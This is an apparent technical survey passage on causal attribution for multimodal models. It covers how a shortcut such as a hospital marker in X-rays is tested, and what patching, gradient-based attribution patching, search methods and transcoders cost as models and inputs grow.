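Even when a model has only one feature, its attribution score may not show whether a small change to that feature will raise or lower the output. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a hospital marker, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as printed), and the comparison input has no marker. In model A, the log-odds of "abnormal" rise steadily from 0 to 2 as the marker gets brighter. In model B, they rise from 0 to 3 at a brightness of 0.8, then fall to 2. Any method that satisfies completeness gives the marker a score of 2 in both models, because each output rises by 2 in total. But dimming the printed marker slightly lowers the log-odds in model A and raises them in model B. If the method also satisfies linearity, the same problem arises in models that add up separate functions of many features.

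The theorem has several limits. If the model is known to be linear, the score and the two inputs determine the slope, and the ambiguity disappears. The score also correctly measures the effect of removing the marker altogether, which lowers the log-odds by 2 in both models. An experimenter who wants to know the effect of dimming the marker can dim it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach of deciding on the question first, then evaluating the model repeatedly. The theorem doesn't cover methods that are not complete or not linear, such as deleting one feature at a time, but these methods are not necessarily reliable.

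The result is mathematical, so it applies to multimodal networks too. It shows that failures are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

### Checking one claim

Take the claim "the model called the X-ray abnormal because of the hospital marker". The classifier that Hasić and colleagues trained on X-rays and reports provides a real case. When they removed the marker, its answer changed from "abnormal" to "normal", while an edit to the report alone left it at "abnormal". A fuller check would start from the same edit and add controls. Here the output measure is the log-odds of "abnormal", the report stays the same throughout, and the figures are invented:

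| Change to the X-ray | Log-odds of "abnormal" |
|---|---|
| none | 3.0 |
| marker painted out | −2.0 |
| patch of equal size painted out elsewhere | 2.9 |
| marker replaced with another hospital's | −1.6 |
| marker moved to the opposite corner | 2.6 |

Painting out the marker lowers the log-odds by 5 and changes the answer. The equal-sized patch makes it unlikely that the painting itself was responsible. The test with the other hospital's marker shows that the model responds to this marker in particular. If the log-odds had stayed near 3 in that test, the claim would have to be about printed markers in general. Moving the marker tests a prediction, so the experimenter should write down the expected result beforehand. The log-odds should change little if the model recognises the marker itself, but drop a lot if it relies on a cue tied to that corner.

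The experimenter next adds the marker to X-rays that the model calls normal. If their log-odds rise from about −4 to 1, the marker is sufficient to change those answers as well. The experimenter should repeat both tests on many patients and report the counts. Even if the answer changes for ten out of ten patients, the true rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The same edits should have almost no effect on a classifier trained without the shortcut.

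If painting out the marker had instead changed nothing, the claim could still be true, because the report might also name the hospital and either cue alone might be enough. Testing this would require removing both cues, then restoring each one separately.

None of these steps requires a heat map or patching inside the model. A heat map is useful earlier, before anyone suspects the marker, and patching is useful for claims about how the marker's effect travels through the model to the answer. The results in the table support the claim that the model, given the same report, would have called this X-ray normal without the marker, though the patient may still be ill.

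## What causal attribution costs as models and inputs grow

Each intervention tests one change, so the cost of causal attribution depends mainly on how many changes the experimenter tries. As an illustration, take a model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 576 visual tokens, and a prompt with 60 text tokens. Explaining a single answer takes this many runs:

| Method | Calculation | Runs |
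|---|---|---|
| delete each of 64 image regions once | 64 + 1 | 65 |
| patch every head at the last token | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| greedy search over 64 regions, by EAGLE's formula | 64 × 65 / 2 | 2,080 |
| patch every token's state in every layer | 32 × 636 | 20,352 |
| exact Shapley values for 64 regions | 2^64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |

At 1,000 runs per second, computing the exact Shapley values would take almost 600 million years. The full patching sweep would take 20 seconds at that speed, but averaging it over 500 questions takes 10 million runs. Experimenters can avoid about half of this computation by reusing the states from layers before each patch, since the patch doesn't change them.

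Smaller components raise the count much further. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports that the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B have 10,240 neurons in each of 34 layers. That makes 348,160 neurons at every position, or 89 million over the 256 visual tokens. Nikankin and colleagues relied on gradient estimates because patching so many components one by one wasn't feasible.

### Time and memory

Chen and colleagues measured the computing resources that their search method, EAGLE, uses for one caption of a COCO photograph. They compared it with two gradient-based methods.

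| Model | EAGLE | LLaVA-CAM | iGOS++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 258 s, 16 GB | 15 s, 37 GB | 36 s, 48 GB |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 418 s, 9 GB | 22 s, 29 GB | 47 s, 72 GB |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 436 s, 18 GB | 22 s, 47 GB | 63 s, 97 GB |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 804 s, 12 GB | 54 s, 82 GB | 40 s, 61 GB |

EAGLE took 15 to 20 times as long as LLaVA-CAM. At 258 seconds per caption, 500 captions would take one GPU a day and a half. The number of parameters did not predict the time well, since the two Qwen models took almost equally long and the 4-billion-parameter InternVL took the longest. InternVL needed only 177 seconds on the short questions of MMVP, so answer length and image size probably matter more than parameter count.

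EAGLE uses less memory than gradient methods because it only runs the model forwards. Gradient methods also run backwards through the network, which normally requires storing the intermediate states of every layer. But this advantage depends heavily on how the gradient methods are run. Gu and colleagues reduced the memory for iGOS++ on LLaVA-1.5 from 93.9 to 18.9 GB, and for LLaVA-CAM from 37.1 to 16.3 GB, by recomputing intermediate states instead of storing them and limiting images to 336 pixels on the longer side, among other savings.

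### Cheaper searches

In Gu and colleagues' tests, greedy search over about 64 regions took 4,090 to 4,250 runs, about twice the number given by EAGLE's formula. The formula counts the sets of regions the search compares, and EAGLE's score needs two runs for each set, one showing only those regions and one hiding them.

TRACE, a sampling method, searches for one good set of regions instead of ranking them all. It tries 32 sets in each of five rounds, so it needs at most 160 model runs, even though there are 151 billion ways to choose 10 of 64 regions. It took 15.8 seconds and 7.2 GB of memory on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, and 22.3 seconds and 13.4 GB on LLaVA-1.5. The gradient methods took about as long.

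With so few samples, TRACE can miss the best set. Gu and colleagues estimate that if one set in 200 is nearly as good as the best, 160 random samples would have a 55% chance of including one. TRACE instead favours regions from the best sets so far, which would raise the chance to 88% if each round increased the odds of sampling a good set by half. The user also has to choose the set size in advance.

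A full ranking remains expensive. One shortcut, called PhaseWin, avoids rescoring every remaining region after each choice. Gu and colleagues ran both greedy search and PhaseWin on RePOPE, with and without a starting set from TRACE:

| Search | Qwen2.5-VL 3B: runs | Insertion | LLaVA-1.5 7B: runs | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | 4,090 | 0.8055 | 4,240 | 0.7683 |
| greedy, starting from TRACE | 3,880 | 0.8045 | 3,990 | 0.7859 |
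| PhaseWin | 2,060 | 0.7783 | 1,710 | 0.7487 |
| PhaseWin, starting from TRACE | 1,930 | 0.7810 | 1,460 | 0.7620 |

Starting greedy search from TRACE saves only about 5% of runs. On LLaVA-1.5, PhaseWin, also started from TRACE, uses about a third as many runs as plain greedy search and scores 0.006 lower. On Qwen, it uses about half as many runs and scores 0.025 lower.

### Attribution patching

These shortcuts reduce the number of changes to the image. Attribution patching instead estimates the results of all the internal patches at once. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a linear approximation to activation patching.

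Let a be one internal state in the corrupted run and a + δ the same state in the clean run, and let M be the logit difference as a function of that state. Restoring the state changes the output by

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which M changes with each entry of the state, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that rate itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, ∇M(a) · δ. The procedure has three passes:

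1. Run the model on the clean input and save every state.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save every state.
3. Run backwards from the logit difference in the corrupted run, which gives the gradient for every state.

Each state's score is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two saved values. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore replace the 20,352 patched runs in the example. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that the same three passes can also score every connection between components. The example model has more than half a million pairs of heads in different layers.

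The estimate fails when the effect isn't close to a straight line. Suppose x measures how strongly a state represents a dog, from 0 in the corrupted run to 3 in the clean run, and the logit difference rises by

M(x) = 4x² / (1 + x²)

This curve starts flat, becomes steep, and levels off towards 4. Restoring the state raises M from 0 to 3.6. The slope is 0 at x = 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0 · 3 = 0. The slope in the clean run is 0.24, so using that gradient instead gives only 0.24 · 3 = 0.72. A component that accounts for nearly the whole effect would therefore look unimportant with either gradient.

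The integrated-gradients version averages the slope at several points between the two runs. For a component u and m points,

effect of u ≈ δ(u) · (1/m) · Σ over i = 1 to m of ∇M, taken at the input i/m of the way from corrupted to clean

Nikankin and colleagues used five points. In the dog example, if mixing the inputs moves x evenly, the slopes at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 are 2.60, 1.61, 0.80, 0.42 and 0.24. Their average is 1.13, which gives an estimate of 3.4, close to the true 3.6. Each point requires one forward and one backward pass, however many components there are.

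A vector halfway between the visual tokens of two photographs may not correspond to any photograph, so the model may process it abnormally, as it can with noise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids these mixtures, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a score passed backwards from layer to layer. The total score stays the same across layers, and the method needs only one backward pass.

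### Errors in the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested text models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that most of attribution patching's error comes from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole later network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections that use only the component therefore can't remove most of the error.

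Zhang and Wang add the second term of the expansion, ½ · δᵀHδ, which takes one more backward pass. They also divide the size of this term by that of the first-order estimate. A ratio well below 1 suggests the estimate is reliable, while a ratio around 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. One can then correct only the components with high ratios.

A single correction can overshoot badly. In the dog example, the second derivative at x = 0 is 8, so the correction adds ½ · 8 · 3² = 36, ten times the true effect. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 4.1. With five steps, Zhang and Wang reduced the error on Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82%.

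They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size, which seems to conflict with the handful of passes described above. The figure is probably so high because they move each component separately from its old value to its new one, which requires a new set of passes for every component. Mixing the whole inputs takes much less compute because all components share the same passes, but it no longer measures the effect of changing one component alone.

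### Screening by gradient and confirming by patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, propose using attribution patching to estimate every component's effect, then running exact patching on the components with the highest estimates. The second step removes components whose effects were overestimated, but it never tests important components whose estimates were near zero. They found two kinds of failure that cause such misses and developed a variant that produces fewer of them. They also provide a way to bound the probability that some misses remain.

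A simple safeguard is to patch a random sample of the rejected components as well. If all 300 components in a sample have negligible effects, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejected components matter, though that could still be about 200 states in a sweep of 20,352.

A study of robot models shows how much the quality of the filter can vary. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both, a vision-language model processes camera images and a written instruction, and a separate module generates the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks, kept the images the same, and changed the instruction in five ways: a synonym, a more general word such as "fruit" for "apple", the opposite direction, an object that wasn't there, or no instruction.

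One study used attribution patching to estimate the effect of each layer of the movement module in GR00T and π0.5 on the error in the predicted movement, then patched some of the layers exactly. The correlation between the estimates and the exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T and 0.089 for π0.5, the latter indistinguishable from zero.

The gradient estimates for π0.5 were least accurate when a direction in the instruction was reversed, such as "left" for "right". In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching showed strongly negative effects. Reversing the direction had the largest estimated positive effect of all the changes to the instruction, so relying on the screening alone would have been misleading. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that those four layers may respond to reversed directions with a threshold or saturation effect, but they don't establish why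 the estimate works for one model and fails for the other.

They also used the gradient estimates to choose which layers to patch. For π0.5, this was probably little better than choosing at random. Screening whole layers is hardly necessary anyway. GR00T's movement module has 32 layers, so patching every layer on 100 steps takes 3,200 runs for each kind of change. Because they changed only the instruction, the study doesn't show whether gradients predict the effects of visual evidence in either model.

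In *MCD*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied screening and confirmation to images and text together, on models with 27, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They wanted to teach smaller models which evidence the large ones use. Most of their prompts contained four worked examples with images, followed by a question about another image. They mixed every content token with a replacement from another prompt, in a random proportion, and ran one backward pass to score all the tokens. This amounts to integrated gradients with a single random point, so the scores take little compute to produce but are noisy.

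They then ran the large model with only the top quarter of the tokens, and again with only that quarter removed. A prompt qualified for this part of the training if removing those tokens changed the model's output more than keeping them alone did, and they used the better half of the qualifying prompts. Small models trained with this check averaged 66.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 63.5% without it. The gain suggests that the check caught some wrong gradient rankings, though it measures how useful the rankings are for training, not how accurate they are.

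### Training transcoders

Explaining a model's decisions in terms of learned features requires a lot of computation before any decision can be analyzed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that most single-layer transcoders took about 3 hours to train on one H200 GPU. Five transcoders for all the layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours. Experiments on just one layer of that model, including the search for good settings, took about 300 hours.

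Analyzing a model with transcoders can take more compute than training the transcoders. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), training transcoders for two small vision encoders took about 80 hours on A40 GPUs, and the experiments with them took another 240.

Transcoders can also be larger than the model they explain. The settings in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* give 163,840 features per layer, or 5.6 million over 34 layers. Each feature has an encoder and a decoder vector of 2,560 numbers each, so the transcoders have 28.5 billion parameters, compared with the model's 4 billion. Damianos and colleagues used 40,960 features per layer, which still makes 7.1 billion parameters. If the number of features grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, doubling that length quadruples the size of each transcoder.

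Damianos and colleagues list models with 27 billion parameters or more as untested. They also warn that their 500 million training tokens may not cover rare or specialised kinds of visual evidence. In the study of Mars and the six-fingered hand, people named the features and assembled the circuits, and faster hardware doesn't reduce that work.

### Larger images, video and long reasoning

If a model keeps the full resolution, doubling an image's width and height quadruples its visual tokens. A sweep over single tokens then needs about four times as many runs, and each run takes at least about four times as long. If a model turns each 48-by-48-pixel square into one token, a 12-megapixel photograph (4,032 by 3,024 pixels) becomes 5,292 visual tokens. With 60 text tokens and 32 layers, the sweep grows from 20,352 runs to 171,264.

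Testing tokens in groups reduces the number of runs. An experimenter could divide 576 visual tokens into 16 blocks of 36, patch each block, and then patch single tokens only in the strongest one. This takes 52 runs per layer instead of 576. But as with the two stop signs, two blocks that hold the same evidence may each look unimportant.

Searches over image regions can use 64 regions at any resolution, but each region covers more detail as resolution increases. Shrinking the image also reduces computation. However, an attribution for a 336-pixel image explains the model's answer to that small image, and its answer to the original may have relied on a detail that is no longer legible.

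Video increases the number of runs needed for both patching and greedy search. A clip of 100 frames with 256 visual tokens each has 25,600 visual tokens, so patching each one at each of 32 layers takes 819,200 runs. With 64 regions in every frame, greedy search would compare more than 20 million sets. Neighbouring frames also repeat most of their content, so removing a dog from one frame may not change the output. It makes more sense to remove the dog from whole stretches of the clip first, then test single frames or regions only within the stretch that affects the output. Wulff and Cangelosi cite 2026 work by Shi and colleagues that extends causal tracing to video models.

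Testing long written reasoning takes relatively little computation if the text stays fixed, because teacher forcing gives the probability of every token in the response in one run. Covering each of 64 regions once takes 65 runs and shows the direct effect of every region on all 3,000 tokens of a long answer. Including the effects that pass through earlier words takes much more computation, because the model has to write the response again after each change, one token at a time, and usually several times to average out chance.

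Yuan and colleagues avoid this by reading the links between tokens from a single run. Their method, VTRACE, builds a table of these links once and reuses it, so attributing the whole response took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 for one part of it. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, while AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the layers, used 87 GB. But the table has an entry for every pair of tokens, so a sequence ten times as long needs a hundred times as many entries. Yuan and colleagues haven't tested VTRACE on several images at once, very long contexts or longer agent tasks.

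### The largest models and closed models

The largest multimodal models in published causal tests seem to have about 72 billion parameters. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched Qwen2-VL 72B on 100 images, and Li and colleagues ran screening tests on models as large as a 72B version of LLaVA-OneVision. Both models are open, so researchers could read and change their internal states.

Gu and colleagues point out that outsiders can only send inputs to many of the strongest multimodal models and receive outputs. Only the developer can use activation patching, attribution patching and transcoders on these models. Outsiders can still cover image regions, edit objects and change words. If the interface returns the probability of the answer, methods such as EAGLE and TRACE work as they do on open models.

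If the model returns only text, one has to estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question repeatedly. With 100 answers per input, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. At that rate, TRACE's 160 masks take 16,000 calls, and a greedy search with two runs per set takes 416,000. The developer may also update the model during the calls, so it helps to repeat the unedited input at intervals to check for changes.

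Testing a specific suspicion is much cheaper. The check on the hospital marker compared five versions of one X-ray, which would take 500 calls.
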